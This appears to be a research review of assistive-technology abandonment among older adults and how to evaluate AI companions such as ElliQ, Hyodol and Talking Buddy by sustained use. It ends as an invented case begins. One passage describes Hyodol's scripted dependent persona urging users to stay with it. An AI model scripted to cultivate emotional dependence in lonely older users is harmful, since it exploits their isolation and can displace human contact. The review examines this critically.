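# Technology abandonment among older adults and the evaluation of AI companions by sustained use

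## What are AI companions for older people, and what does it mean to abandon one?

AI companions for older people are conversational systems they use for company or emotional support. Some are small robots or dolls. Others have no body and reach people by phone, through a smart speaker or on a screen. Most also do practical tasks, such as reminding someone to take medicine. Interest in them comes partly from a shortage of carers. In South Korea, home to several of these products, the number of people over 65 has doubled in 15 years, and they make up more than a fifth of the population, according to The Star's *‘They said AI saved me’* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times story.

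Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a companion is doing its user any good. Three women might accept the same talking robot from their county and like it in the first week. Six months later, one could be playing a quiz with it after breakfast and then going out, another could have put it in a drawer, and the third could be talking to it from morning to night and no longer seeing her friends. An agency that counted only acceptances, or asked about satisfaction only at the end of the first week, would record all three as successes.

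For more than thirty years, rehabilitation researchers have studied why people give up assistive technology, meaning devices or systems that help a person do what age, illness or disability makes difficult. Whether their findings apply to AI companions depends on what these companions are and what counts as giving one up.

### The kinds of companion in use

The best-known tabletop robot is ElliQ, from the Israeli company Intuition Robotics. It looks like a small lamp with a swivelling head, next to a touch screen, and it starts conversations without waiting for a command. *Forget Gen Z* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the routine of Anthony Niemiec, an 88-year-old widower in Beacon, New York, who has had one for about four years. In the morning it greets him, asks how he slept, tells him the weather and may suggest a workout. Later he may play games, look at pictures of the Grand Canyon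 on a virtual trip, or join an online bingo session with hundreds of other older people. Sometimes he tells the robot to leave him alone for a while. AARP's *How Older Adults Are Using Robots to Reduce Isolation, Bolster Health* profiles Dena Divelbiss, a 63-year-old in Maryland who has kept hers beside her favourite chair since February 2025 and also relies on it to remember ten medications. These are two examples of continued use, but they don't show how common it is.

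Hyodol, a soft doll with pigtails, is the South Korean counterpart. Its maker says about 14,500 are in use. Geo News' *In ageing South Korea, AI dolls care for the elderly* (2026), an AFP report, follows Bang Chun-ja, a 78-year-old who lives alone and became severely depressed after back surgery. The doll greets her when she comes home, plays songs when she is bored, reminds her about meals and medicine, and says it loves her. She told AFP that she prefers the doll to people, because "when I'm with Hyodol, I never get hurt". Earlier robot animals such as PARO, a furry seal for people with dementia, could be stroked but could not hold a conversation.

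AI companions that call by phone need no new equipment. Talking Buddy, from the Korean company Naver Cloud, calls tens of thousands of older people who live alone in isolation or poverty. Each call lasts two to five minutes and covers health, meals, sleep and mood (Naver, 2026). Chung Yun-hee, 77, was vomiting when it called and managed only a few words. An automatic alert went to a social worker, who got her help, which led to an operation. The software can draw on earlier calls, and it later asked her how she was recovering. It also makes mistakes, such as offering to send bags of rice to a resident who was short of money, and social workers monitor the conversations partly to catch such errors.

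Smart speakers have been in older people's homes for years, but until recently they could handle only a fixed set of commands. *Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents* (Zubatiy, Pokharel and colleagues, 2026) describes an ongoing project to put Amazon Echo Dots into apartments in an assisted living community. The speakers use Robin, a program that runs on a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT). Robin starts a check-in twice a day, at times the resident has picked, and may bring up the weather, a reminder or an activity on the community's schedule. It also has a profile of each resident's hobbies and preferences. Robin is an example of an AI companion, but its deployment is at too early a stage to provide evidence about them.

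General chatbots are hard to classify as companions. Older people use ChatGPT and its competitors to plan travel, look up health information and get help with writing. Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* reports that the developers did not build these products as companions and describe companionship as a rare use, but some people do use them that way. It is less clear how many of those people are old. Pew Research Center's *Majority of Americans 50 and older don't use chatbots* (2026) reports that chatbot use is rising across age groups in the United States, though most Americans over 50 still do not use chatbots. In the same February 2026 survey, 20% of people aged 65 and over used chatbots to search for information, against 54% of adults under 30. Older adults were also less likely than adults under 30 to report getting emotional support from chatbots, according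 to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). Findings about young people's attachment to chatbots may therefore be a poor guide to how an 80-year-old will respond to a companion doll provided by a council.

### Who provides them

Some people buy a companion for themselves or for a parent. The ElliQ robot costs $250 to start and at least $40 a month after that. But many users pay nothing because a public agency supplies the companion. New York State's Office for the Aging gives ElliQ robots away, and Washington State began paying for them in 2026 through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes (Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues, 2026, *Building a companion*).

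Korean local governments provide AI companions to older people. Bang's doll came from her municipality, and other authorities rent them. Once a city or county adopts Talking Buddy, social workers encourage people to enrol. On Jeju Island, the authorities distribute "AI care speakers" to older people living alone. The speakers provide company, music and medication reminders, and connect to the emergency services when someone calls for help, according to Smart City Korea (2024), a government site.

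Older people also come to AI companions through care homes and senior living facilities. Marvin, an 83-year-old resident of a facility in the Bronx, talks with an AI companion called Meela three times a week about sport, music and the 1950s and 1960s. The National Council on Aging, an American charity, describes his case in *Can AI Help Older Adults Age Well?*.

These arrangements affect how to interpret acceptance figures. A person who says yes to a social worker may want company or the emergency alert, or may not want to seem ungrateful. The agency also has its own interests, such as saving staff time on welfare calls, and Naver's report lists local governments as beneficiaries alongside the people who receive the calls.

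### Using, stopping and depending

Uptake means accepting a technology and starting to use it. Sustained use means continuing to use it after the first weeks or months, and a figure for sustained use is meaningful only if the period is given. Retention is the number of people still using the technology at a given date, as a share of everyone who started. Abandonment means stopping, for any reason, after starting.

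Suppose a city offers a doll to 100 people, and 80 take it home and begin talking to it. Uptake is 80%. If 40 of them still use it after six months, retention is 50%, and the other 40 have abandoned it. Suppose also that the original 80 averaged ten conversations a day in the first month, while the remaining 40 average 15. The average per active user has risen by half, yet total conversations have fallen from 800 a day to 600. Figures like the 50 interactions a day per user that Axios quotes from ElliQ's maker therefore call for caution, because nobody can work out from such an average how many people have sent the robot back.

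Even an accurate count of interactions can overstate successful use. Zubatiy and colleagues studied ordinary Google smart speakers before Robin, placing them with people who had mild cognitive impairment (a decline in memory or thinking that falls short of dementia) and with the partners who cared for them. The logs counted each failed command as an interaction, so some of the heaviest users were people repeating commands the speaker had misunderstood. In a smaller deployment for medication reminders, about 38% of all interactions came from such breakdowns.

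A novelty effect is interest or benefit that comes from a thing being new and fades with familiarity, so the first weeks of use may be unrepresentative. Study dropout means leaving a research study, which is different from abandoning the technology. Someone may stop filling in questionnaires but keep using the robot, or fill in every questionnaire long after they have stopped using it.

Often nobody decides to abandon a companion, although the word "abandonment" suggests a decision. In the hypothetical city, the 20 people who never started using the doll did not abandon it. Some will have declined it, and others may have wanted it but failed to get it running. *How useful is AI for older adults?* (Green, 2026) cites a report by AARP, an American organisation for people over 50, that attributes the shortcomings of some products for older people to complicated setup, unclear instructions and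 unsuitable homes. An executive at Intuition Robotics told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the biggest obstacle with ElliQ is often getting people to remember their Wi-Fi password.

Some of the 40 who started and stopped chose to, perhaps because they found the doll childish or tiresome, or because they had made a friend and needed it less. Others stopped without choosing to. A stroke can take away the speech that a voice system requires, and worsening dementia or deafness can make the conversation impossible to follow. Use also ends when the user dies, and what should then happen to a robot that holds years of personal information is unsettled. *Robot study gives seniors say in era of AI* (Sweatman, 2026) reports that Clara Xie, a doctoral student in computer science, is studying that question with older people.

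Finally, a provider can take the product away. Unlike a walking frame, a companion that needs a subscription or a remote server may stop working when its manufacturer closes. Robin, for example, relies on a language model that its researchers host. A council that lets a contract lapse could end the calls for people who looked forward to them. Those people would look the same in a retention figure as someone who threw the doll out in the second week, although they have lost something they valued and the other person may be relieved.

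Continued use also needs careful interpretation, because it may reflect functional reliance or emotional dependence. Functional reliance is needing a device to do something one values, as a person may need a wheelchair to go out. If Divelbiss could not keep track of her ten medications without ElliQ, she would be functionally reliant on it, which isn't obviously a problem. Emotional dependence is an attachment to an AI companion marked by distress without it or difficulty limiting its use. Fondness alone doesn't meet that definition. Bang's preference for the doll doesn't show whether she is emotionally dependent on it without evidence of how she copes when it goes away for repair.

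Displacement, which is different from dependency, happens when time with an AI companion replaces time with people. Bang already had little contact with her daughter, so she could in principle become dependent without losing much human company. NCOA warns older people and their families about both dependency and displacement. Berlinger and colleagues point out that longitudinal datasets on older adults' use of AI tools do not yet exist, so these are reasonable worries more than established findings.

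### Why compare a companion with a walking frame?

The comparison rests mostly on who the users are and how they get the device. Many are frail, recovering from illness, or losing some ability, and their needs can change within months. Often someone else chose the product. In the Google speaker deployments, care partners largely set up the personalised functions, such as reminders, for the person with cognitive impairment, and many of those partners were old themselves. The device also has to work in the user's home, where a wheelchair may not fit through a bathroom door and a loud television can interfere with Talking Buddy. These problems are common in rehabilitation, and companions are likely to have them too.

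Researchers have sometimes made the comparison themselves. Zubatiy and colleagues used to present the smart speaker as a "compensatory technology" that fills a widening gap as a person's abilities decline. They have dropped that framing for Robin, which they describe as a conversational partner for people who live independently. Berlinger and colleagues liken ElliQ to a robotic prosthesis because it adapts through repeated interactions with one person, but they think its persona and social purpose set it apart.

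The comparison may fail because Hyodol, unlike a walking frame, converses with its user and encourages its own use. Kim Ji-hee, who heads the company, wrote an early script for when a user comes home: "Grandma, where have you been? I waited for you all day." The doll then asks to come along next time, and at other moments it asks the user to pat its head or hold its hand. Kim deliberately gave it a dependent character because she thinks older people feel empty when nobody needs them. She may be right, but a user who stays in with the doll may be responding to a script, which makes it harder to infer benefit from use.

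Phone services generate use more directly, by calling the person. A Korean trial on the ISRCTN registry provides for two automated calls a week, with up to three further attempts if the person does not answer. A log of answered calls would therefore partly measure how often the software dials. A walking frame is used only when the user or a carer reaches for it, so regular use is at least some evidence that it helps.

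Developers can also design against overuse. Intuition Robotics' code of ethics commits the company to limiting how often ElliQ approaches its user each day and to promoting contact with other people, and Meela's developers have programmed it to steer residents towards activities and other people. The evidence for the ElliQ limits is the company's own account of its intentions, in a paper its chief executive co-wrote, and includes no measurements of how users behave. Still, the commitment distinguishes ElliQ from older assistive devices such as walking frames, whose makers have rarely had to consider whether customers might become too attached to the product.

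## How often are assistive devices abandoned, and why?

Rehabilitation researchers commonly put the abandonment rate at about 30% one year after delivery, according to Spiliotopoulou, Atwal and McIntyre's *The use of evidence-based guidance to enable reliable and accurate measurements* (2017). Atlas of Science's *How much does abandonment of assistive technology cost Italy’s national health service?* describes 30% as the threshold researchers use between low and high rates.

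*Predictors of assistive technology abandonment* (Phillips and Zhao, 1993), a much-cited early survey, reported a similar number. It asked 227 adults with various disabilities how they had chosen and obtained their devices, how well the devices worked and whether they still used them. The respondents had completely abandoned 29.3% of their devices. Some of the devices were more than five years old, so this isn't a one-year rate. It is also a percentage of devices, not people. Someone who kept a wheelchair and a grab rail but gave up a reaching tool would add two devices in use and one abandoned.

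Phillips and Zhao found that people abandoned mobility aids more often than other devices. Abandonment was highest in the first year and again after five years of use. The early peak may come from devices that never suited their owners, and the later one from worn-out equipment and changes in the owners' bodies. If so, a three-month trial would miss the later peak and part of the early one. Even Anthony Niemiec, the widower in Beacon who has had his ElliQ for about four years, has not yet reached the five-year mark.

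### What went wrong with the devices

Four factors were significantly associated with abandonment in the 1993 survey, including a failure to consider the user's opinion when choosing the device. For example, a therapist might order a wheeled walker for a man who asked for a stick because his flat is up two flights of stairs. Even if the walker is excellent, he may never use it.

Involving users means helping them take measurements as well as asking what they would like. Equipment that doesn't fit the person or the room is likely to go unused, so Spiliotopoulou and colleagues gave a measuring guide to 25 health professionals and 26 older people. Without the guide, 12 of the older people could not measure the distance from the floor to the back of the knee, which determines how high a chair should be. With it, participants completed 36 of the 40 measurements they had previously left blank.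 The researchers did not test whether better measuring reduced abandonment.

Easy procurement was also associated with abandonment. A hospital that gives every departing patient a reaching tool will give many to people who would never have asked for one, whereas someone who has tried two models and waited six weeks for the paperwork probably wants the device. But the survey found only an association, and making devices harder to get could shut out people who need them and can't cope with forms. If the pattern carries over to AI companions, a county that gives robots away should expect many people to accept them and a good number to stop using them early.

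Poor performance is the most obvious of the four. Owners soon stop trusting a wheelchair that pulls to the left or an alarm that calls the neighbours out when nothing is wrong.

*Assistive Technology Abandonment* (Petrie, Carmien and Lewis, 2018) reports that the remaining factor, a change in the user's needs or priorities, had the strongest association with abandonment. This factor covers both recovery and decline. Abandonment includes a woman putting away her walker because her new hip has healed, and a man with macular degeneration, a disease that destroys central vision, putting away his magnifier because it is no longer strong enough. Some changes are temporary, such as a Parkinson's tremor that worsens until a new dose of medicine controls it, but the user may still abandon a device that is hard to readjust.

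Petrie and colleagues call abandonment positive when someone stops using a device because they no longer need it or have found something better. For example, phone apps have replaced the dedicated gadgets that blind people once used to tell the colour of their clothes. An overall abandonment rate doesn't show how many cases are of this kind.

### Older people's reasons

Phillips and Zhao's respondents were disabled adults in general. Among older people, and especially those with dementia, needs more often change because abilities decline. Sriram, Jenkinson and Peters (2021), in *Carers’ experiences of assistive technology use in dementia care*, surveyed 201 people in the UK who looked after someone with dementia living at home. Of the 85 carers who gave reasons for no longer using a device, 69 (81%) said the person with dementia could no longer use it. (The paper's text gives the number who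 had stopped using something as 88, but its percentages fit 85.) Carers could choose several reasons. Sixteen had replaced the device with a better one, 14 said the person no longer wanted it, and only five said it had stopped working.

A device can suit someone when they get it and be useless to them within a year. Petrie and colleagues quote earlier work that calls it a myth that users' requirements "need to be assessed just once", and dementia is perhaps the clearest counterexample.

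The 81% figure is weakened by coming from carers. Only seven of the 201 carers said the person with dementia had chosen the technology alone, while 43% of carers had chosen it by themselves. A carer who picked the device may report that the person couldn't use it when the person would have said they disliked it. The survey also required carers to have used at least one device in the previous year, so it left out households that had given up on technology before then.

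Carers reported pendant alarms, which a person wears and presses to call for help, as no longer in use more often than any other device (35 carers). But pendant alarms were also among the most common devices, and 66 carers still had one in use. Assuming that no carer counted the same kind of device as both current and discarded, 35% of those who had tried a pendant alarm had stopped. The rate was higher for audio books, at 52% (22 of 42). It was lower for voice assistants such as Alexa, which three of 24 carers said were no longer in use, though these numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion.

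Older people report a wider range of complaints when researchers interview them. *Patient and Carer-Related Facilitators and Barriers to the Adoption of Assistive Technologies* (Malden, McGill and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 95 qualitative studies of technology for the care of people aged 60 and over. Difficulty of use came up most often. People with stiff fingers or poor memory struggled with small lettering, fiddly buttons and complicated screens. Many also had malfunctions, such as batteries that ran down too soon, false alarms and software that crashed.

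Older people and carers raised different objections. Stigma was a significant barrier for older people, especially with devices worn on the body, but it did not appear in the studies that interviewed only carers. Older people were also more likely than carers to object that technology might replace human contact. A daughter who chooses a device for her mother may therefore overlook the stigma that will make her mother stop wearing it.

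These studies cannot show how often each barrier leads people to stop using a technology, and most were small, with a moderate or high risk of bias. Many of the barriers also have more to do with starting to use a technology than with stopping. Malden and colleagues sorted the barriers using the Technology Acceptance Model, which predicts whether people intend to use a technology from how useful and easy they think it is. Most of the barriers, including cost, privacy and stigma, fell under intention to use.

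### Do 78% of people abandon their hearing aids?

The most alarming statistic in this literature is an abandonment rate of "up to 78%" for hearing aids. Petrie and colleagues attribute it to a 1999 conference paper by Martin and McCormack and the 1996 edition of Marcia Scherer's book *Living in the State of Stuck*. *Psychosocial Impact of Assistive Devices and Other Technologies* (Jiménez-Arberas and Díez, 2021) repeats it. *From abandonment to adoption* (Barak Ventura, Hamilton-Fletcher and Rizzo, 2026) calls the rate "contemporary" but cites the 2005 edition of Scherer's book. None of the three papers gives a country, a sample size or a follow-up period. The figure is therefore at least thirty years old, and because "up to" marks it as the highest rate anyone had reported, it is a poor guide to the usual rate.

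Jiménez-Arberas and Díez found a much lower rate than 78% in their own study. They interviewed 137 hearing-aid users in Spain, and 12 months later 25 of them (18%) had stopped using their aids. They had recruited participants through associations for deaf people, whose members may be more committed to their aids than most users. At the first interview, participants rated how the device affected their competence, their willingness to take part in things and their self-esteem. Those who later stopped had given lower ratings, and self-esteem had the strongest correlation with stopping (−0.63). Because participants gave these ratings before anyone stopped, hindsight cannot explain the connection.

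*Association between the home-to-healthcare center distance and hearing aid abandonment*, a Chilean survey of 455 older people with hearing aids, found the same rate, with 18% never wearing them. The non-users' most common complaint was discomfort in noisy places, which 43% mentioned. About a quarter reported little or no benefit, and similar numbers had trouble handling the aid or found it uncomfortable. Only 13% did not need it. These reasons mostly concern the device's performance, whereas the main reason in the dementia survey was the user's decline.

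Other estimates are higher. *Factors Impacting the Use or Rejection of Hearing Aids*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones), puts non-use at 38%, though it combines very different studies and rates the quality of the evidence as low. Hearing Review's *Duke University study finds hearing aids are underused* (2006), a trade magazine's account of a literature review, reports that only a third of owners use their aids. That would mean 67% non-use, an outlier that conflicts with the surveys. The evidence as a whole makes non-use by 15% to 40% of owners much more credible than 78%.

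One source of confusion may be a different statistic of almost the same size. Jiménez-Arberas and Díez cite a World Health Organization estimate that 77% of Europeans who would benefit from a hearing aid do not use one. This figure measures unmet need, and most of those people may never have owned a hearing aid.

### How the same facts give different rates

The choice of denominator alone can produce a gap that large. *A health policy for hearing impairment in older Australians* cites an American study of 1,629 people aged 48 to 95, in which 20% of those with hearing loss had ever used an aid and 29% of owners no longer did. Out of every 100 people with hearing loss, about 20 had tried an aid, six of whom had stopped and 14 of whom still used one. So 86% of people with hearing loss were not using an aid, although only 29% of owners had abandoned theirs. *Hearing Aid Use and Associated Factors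 in South Korea* reports that earlier estimates of hearing-aid use ranged from 14% to 33%. Those figures also cover everyone with hearing loss, so subtracting them from 100 does not give an abandonment rate, because the remainder includes people who never used an aid.

Riemer-Reiss and Wacker, in *Assistive Technology Use and Abandonment among College Students with Disabilities*, found that 53 students had abandoned 51 devices between them. This count can't be converted to an abandonment rate without the number of devices the students started with, and it describes young people rather than older adults.

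The definition of abandonment matters nearly as much. In the Chilean sample, 18% never wore their hearing aids. The figure rises to 26% when it includes those who almost never wore them, 40% when it also includes those who wore them one to four days a week, and 49% when it includes everyone who wore them less than daily. *Determinants of Continuance Intention to Use Hearing Aids among Older Adults* gives 30–50% for older people who either use their aids irregularly or have stopped using them for good. That range combines two different groups, because someone who wears hearing aids only to church has not abandoned them.

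Switching causes a similar problem with mobility aids. In *Tracking mobility-related assistive technology in an outcomes study*, only 23.3% of participants still had their original device as their main aid at follow-up. The other 77% had not all abandoned it, since some still used it as a secondary aid. The researchers identified seven patterns of use, which differed in whether people had stopped, whether they used more than one aid and which they relied on most. Barak Ventura and colleagues count replacement by a different type of device as abandonment, so under their definition a patient who progresses from a walker to a stick has abandoned the walker.

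Abandonment rates also depend on the length of follow-up and the type of device. Barak Ventura and colleagues report a range of 17% to 50% for optical aids in research from the 1980s and 1990s. A 2018 study found that 17% of magnifiers, filters and similar aids from a low-vision clinic had been abandoned after only three months. That is lower than Phillips and Zhao's 29.3%, but their respondents had had years to stop using their devices, so the difference does not show that magnifiers are less likely to be abandoned.

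Study dropout can also hide a great deal of abandonment. *Results of hearing aids use dispensed by a publicly-funded health service* describes a Brazilian follow-up in which 26 of 200 people (13%) wore no hearing aid after one year. Another 176 people had been selected but did not take part in the assessment. The rate among all 376 would be 7% if everyone missing still wore an aid, and 54% if they had all stopped. Neither extreme is likely, but people who have stopped wearing their aids have less reason to attend an appointment about them, so 13% is probably too low.

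### Reasons remembered afterwards

Even a well-defined abandonment rate doesn't explain why people stopped using a device, and researchers have mostly relied on asking them later. Petrie and colleagues object that the usual record of abandonment is a narrative account, sometimes written long after the event. By then a user may have forgotten what led to the decision, such as a week of sore hands, or settled on a simpler explanation. They add that services often treat the fact that a device wasn't abandoned as proof that they chose the right one. Their criticism of retrospective accounts applies to Phillips and Zhao's survey, which asked people to look back over years of ownership, and more strongly to the dementia survey, in which someone else answered from memory on the user's behalf.

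One paper proposes collecting data while people are still using their devices. With one phone app, users of wheelchairs, walkers and artificial legs answer a two-minute set of questions seven times a day about what they were doing, whether they were using the device, any problems with it, and their mood and tiredness. With a second app, they can report a problem when it happens. In pilot tests people found the questions easy, but phones in power-saving mode delayed or blocked the prompts. The paper contains no abandonment results, so it doesn't show whether reasons recorded on the day differ from reasons recalled a year later. Answering questions seven times a day would also be a burden for a frail 85-year-old and impossible for many people with dementia.

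Eight years later, the evidence had not improved much. Barak Ventura and colleagues judge the basic literature on abandonment to be "both limited and outdated", and they want researchers to check continued use at fixed dates. Their article concerns blindness and low vision and draws partly on their own professional experience, but the problem seems to be wider, because the hearing-aid figure they present as current is also old. Data on digital products are especially thin. The same researchers suspect that people abandon apps at least as often as hearing aids, but they acknowledge that their evidence is anecdotal. They describe their concerns about the abandonment of AI devices as hypotheses that still need testing.

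They also describe people losing a product because its maker discontinued it, a cause that fits none of the four factors from 1993. For example, Microsoft ended Soundscape, an app that helped blind people find their way by sound, despite strong support from its users.

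## Can matching the person to the technology predict who will keep using it?

Many causes of abandonment can be identified before a device is delivered, such as stairs that a client can't climb with a walker, or a client who has already said she doesn't want one. An assessment could not have predicted that Microsoft would withdraw Soundscape. Matching Person and Technology (MPT) is a model and a set of questionnaires for finding the foreseeable problems in advance. The American researcher Marcia Scherer began work on it in 1986, according to MDWiki's *Matching person and technology model*, and built it from the reasons disabled people gave for using devices or giving them up.

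Asking these questions would probably help a service avoid some bad choices. But there is only limited evidence that the answers predict who will keep using a device. Most of it comes from working-age adults or rehabilitation patients, and none of the studies below tested an AI companion.

### From the first worksheet to the follow-up

MPT sorts the influences on use into three groups: the person, their surroundings and the technology. *Rethinking Wearable Activity Trackers as Assistive Technologies*, by Li, Peng and colleagues, describes what belongs in each. The personal group includes mood, motivation, self-esteem and a sense of control. The surroundings include the building, family support, funding, training and how other people react to the device. The technology group covers cost, appearance, repairs, the physical and mental effort the device requires, and "useworthiness", or whether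 the device is worth the trouble. A hearing aid may be easy to operate and still not seem worth wearing to someone who goes days without seeing anyone.

In *Consequences Of Completing A Comprehensive At Selection Assessment*, Sax and Scherer divide the assessment process into eight steps. It begins with a worksheet of the client's goals and possible ways to reach them, which may include changing the home instead of buying a device. Two more forms record what help the client has used before, how satisfied they were with it, and how they get on with technology in general. It is useful for the professional to know about devices the client owns but doesn't use before suggesting another.

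The fourth step is the main questionnaire, the Assistive Technology Device Predisposition Assessment (ATD PA), which has 66 items. In the first nine, clients rate abilities such as hearing, memory and mobility. In another 12, they rate how satisfied they are with parts of their lives, such as their health and freedom to go where they want, and indicate where they would most like an improvement. Another 33 cover mood, independence, motivation and support from family, friends and therapists. The last 12 are about a particular device: whether the client expects it to help, would feel safe using it, could fit it into their routine and would be embarrassed to use it in front of friends. Each of these 12 is worth up to five points, so a score of 60 means the client expects the greatest possible benefit.

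After the client tries the device, the professional looks for signs of trouble and plans how to deal with them. The eighth step is a follow-up.

Professionals also fill in their own forms to compare their view with the client's (Scherer and Craddock, 2002). If a man expects to be ashamed of his walker and his therapist has listed no obstacles, they need to talk before anyone orders it. The client's own answers matter because professionals are poor at guessing them. Shirley Ryan AbilityLab's *Assistive Technology Device Predisposition Assessment*, a rehabilitation hospital's guide to the questionnaire, describes an early test in which 30 professionals and graduate students rated the same three potential users. The raters agreed well about the device but poorly about what the users were like and what incentive they had to use it.

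At follow-up, clients answer the device questions again, this time about the benefit they have actually had. Anyone who has stopped using the device explains why. If a woman expected a scooter to get her to the shops and it hasn't, the professional can find out whether the problem is the battery, the kerbs or her confidence.

The ATD PA alone takes 30 to 60 minutes and sometimes longer, which is a lot to ask of a frail person, though services can use single sections. Sax and Scherer asked rehabilitation students who had tried the full process whether they would keep using it, and the students overwhelmingly said yes. But the project counted for 45% of their grade in a course Sax had designed, and the researchers did not check whether any client kept using a device.

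### Do the scores predict use?

Federici (2024), in *Matching Person and Technology (MPT)*, says the process has good reliability and validity. Reliability means that a questionnaire gives consistent results, and it varies between measures. At a Greek rehabilitation centre, 115 people with an average age of 62 gave almost the same answers when they repeated the questionnaire (0.981, where 1 is perfect agreement). SCIRE Project's *Research Summary* (2022), an independent review of the ATD PA, includes a study of 139 people discharged from hospital with mobility devices. In that study, the well-being scale had a reliability of 0.90, but the scale for support from others had a reliability of only 0.47. Even a reliable questionnaire may not predict who will keep using a device.

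The largest attempt to test prediction involved about 150 American vocational counsellors and 159 of their clients, whose average age was 38. Three to four months after the assessment, the clients rated how well their device matched their needs. The average was 6.2 out of 10 in the 2002 group and 8.1 in the 2004 group. Shirley Ryan AbilityLab's guide, last updated by Scherer and one other person, counts these averages as preliminary support for the questionnaire's power to predict a good match. But a group average can't show whether the people with better scores at the start ended up with better matches. The guide also reports that items on the questionnaire distinguished better matches from worse ones, but doesn't give the size of the difference. Even if the difference was large, satisfaction after three months is not the same as use after a year.

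Two smaller studies compared people who used their devices with people who didn't. In one, summarised by SCIRE Project, 18 adults with spinal cord injuries reported on 44 devices. Only two items separated users from non-users, which were whether the device fitted the person's routine and whether they felt secure using it. People had replaced or no longer needed most of the unused devices. They had abandoned or thrown away only three, which is too few to support a prediction of abandonment.

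The more recent study, *Predisposition to the Use/Non-Use of Mobility Aids in People with Neurological Impairment* (Jiménez Arberas, Pousada García and Ordoñez Fernández, 2026), is also more discouraging. The researchers gave the ATD PA to 80 people in Spain, 14 of whom had stopped or interrupted their use of a mobility aid. Those 14 did not differ significantly from the rest on any item. A separate analysis linked stopping to frequent frustration, frequent anger, and wanting to go to school or work. But with more than 50 items and the usual 5% significance threshold, about three would look related to stopping by chance alone.

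The paper nevertheless associates stopping with feeling healthier and more able to look after oneself. This is plausible, since people who recover may no longer need a walking stick, but the finding rests on correlations between answers among the 14 people who had stopped, not on a difference between them and those who continued. Jiménez Arberas and colleagues acknowledge that 14 people are too few to rule out a real difference. They add that the answers may reflect people's experience after they had cut back, so even a clear difference would not have shown that the questionnaire could predict who would stop.

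The Spanish hearing-aid study, which used a different questionnaire, did find lower ratings among people who later stopped. Its participants already had their aids and described how the aids affected them. The two items that stood out in the spinal-injury study were also about living with the device. These are small studies of different products, but they suggest that a few weeks' experience may predict future use better than a personality profile taken beforehand. If so, the trial and the follow-up may be the most valuable parts of MPT.

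Li and colleagues applied the model to people over 65. They interviewed 20 who had worn activity trackers for more than six months, with an average of almost 32 months. The participants credited their continued use mainly to their own determination, followed by encouragement from family, friends and doctors, and by features that set goals and reported progress. But the researchers interviewed only people who were still using a tracker, so they could not tell whether those who gave theirs up had been just as determined.

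### Does careful assessment reduce abandonment?

A questionnaire that fails to predict who will keep using a device could still help if answering it led people to choose better devices. The most striking evidence for careful assessment comes from a rehabilitation centre in northern Italy, where Verza, Carvalho and colleagues followed 54 people with multiple sclerosis who obtained 151 devices between 1997 and 2002 (*An interdisciplinary approach to evaluating the need for assistive technology*, 2006). For the first three years, a doctor prescribed equipment on a physiotherapist's recommendation. In 2000, an occupational therapist and a psychologist joined them, and the team began following a standard protocol. Abandonment fell from 25 of 67 devices (37.3%) to eight of 84 (9.5%).

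That is a large drop, but other things may have changed at the centre around 2000, and there was no comparison group that kept the old system. The later devices also had less time to be abandoned, unless the researchers followed every device for the same period. This probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because patients gave up most of the abandoned devices immediately or within a year. The 54 patients obtained almost three devices each, so a few people who disliked equipment in general could have changed the figures a lot.

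The study also doesn't show that MPT works. Its abstract describes a team protocol without naming the model, and the benefit might have come from the occupational therapist, the psychologist or more time with each patient. The psychologist may have mattered because many patients had trouble accepting their devices. *Usability, occupational performance and satisfaction evaluation of a smart environment* reports that lack of acceptance by the patient made up 30.3% of the reasons for abandoning or not using a device in Verza's study. Some patients saw the equipment as confirmation that they were disabled.

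I would expect a similar assessment to prevent some poor placements of AI companions, but a trial would have to show it.

### Intention and changing needs

The Technology Acceptance Model (TAM) is simpler. It predicts whether people intend to use a technology from how useful and easy to use they think it is. Researchers usually measure these beliefs by asking people how much they agree with a few statements. Malden and colleagues chose TAM for their review partly because practitioners and patients tend to prefer a simple model. TAM suits a company that wants to know why people turn its product down.

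Asking people whether they intend to use a product does little to predict who will still be using it a year later. Suppose 100 people accept a talking robot and 95 of them say they intend to use it every day. If 40 have stopped a year later, at least 35 of those 40 had intended to use it daily. Almost everyone who accepts a robot intends to use it, so intentions can't do much to distinguish those who continue from those who stop. People also state their intentions before they have experienced problems such as repeated jokes or a lost Wi-Fi connection. Asking again after a month would help, but by then the researcher would be measuring their reaction to the product.

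Sometimes an older person never formed an intention to use a device that researchers could measure, because somebody else got it. Peek, Luijkx and colleagues, in *Origins and consequences of technology acquirement by independent-living seniors*, visited 33 people in a Dutch city three times between 2012 and 2014. Most were in their seventies. Together they acquired 93 electrical devices, from coffee machines to personal alarms, and the researchers discussed 60 of these with them in detail. Of the 60, 45 had turned out well and 15 badly. The 15 included devices that people used little or didn't like, so 25% is not an abandonment rate.

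Most of the bad outcomes arose in one of two ways. Sometimes a relative or an organisation supplied a device that the older person had shown little or no desire for. For example, a home care organisation gave all its clients personal alarms, and three of the participants who received one did not use it fully. A fourth used it as intended but had worn an alarm before. In other cases, people bought something only because it was attractive, often on special offer. One woman felt guilty about a laptop she had hardly used.

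Peek and colleagues built a model from these histories, the Cycle of Technology Acquirement by Independent-Living Seniors (C-TAILS). It starts with the person's situation, including the challenges of living independently, the tools they already have, their beliefs about technology, and the influence of relatives and organisations. Then something changes, such as a phone breaking, a friend showing off a tablet, or a doctor recommending exercise. The change may give the person a reason to want a device, and someone has to supply the money and effort to get it. The results, good or bad, become part of the person's situation when the next change occurs.

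C-TAILS therefore treats need as changing over time, whereas TAM usually measures it once. MPT falls somewhere between them because its follow-up can detect a change, but only if the service carries it out. For one person in the Dutch study, a replacement mobile phone could not make up for the cognitive decline that had made the old one difficult to use. A high score on the day of purchase would have been accurate at the time but would soon have been out of date.

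The Dutch study probably understates how often declining health ends the use of a device, because it analyzes only the participants who completed all three visits. Of the 53 people who took part in the first visit, 20 left, and many of those had died, fallen ill, developed cognitive impairment or moved out of independent living. The researchers also used C-TAILS only to explain what happened to these participants, not to forecast what would happen to others. Gifts are not always abandoned, since many of the long-term users whom Li and colleagues interviewed had received their trackers from family or friends.

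### An 84-year-old and a talking robot

An invented case shows what MPT could add. Joan is 84, lives alone and has poor hearing. Her husband died four months ago. Her daughter, who lives two hours away, offers to buy her a talking robot, and an occupational therapist agrees to assess whether it would suit Joan.

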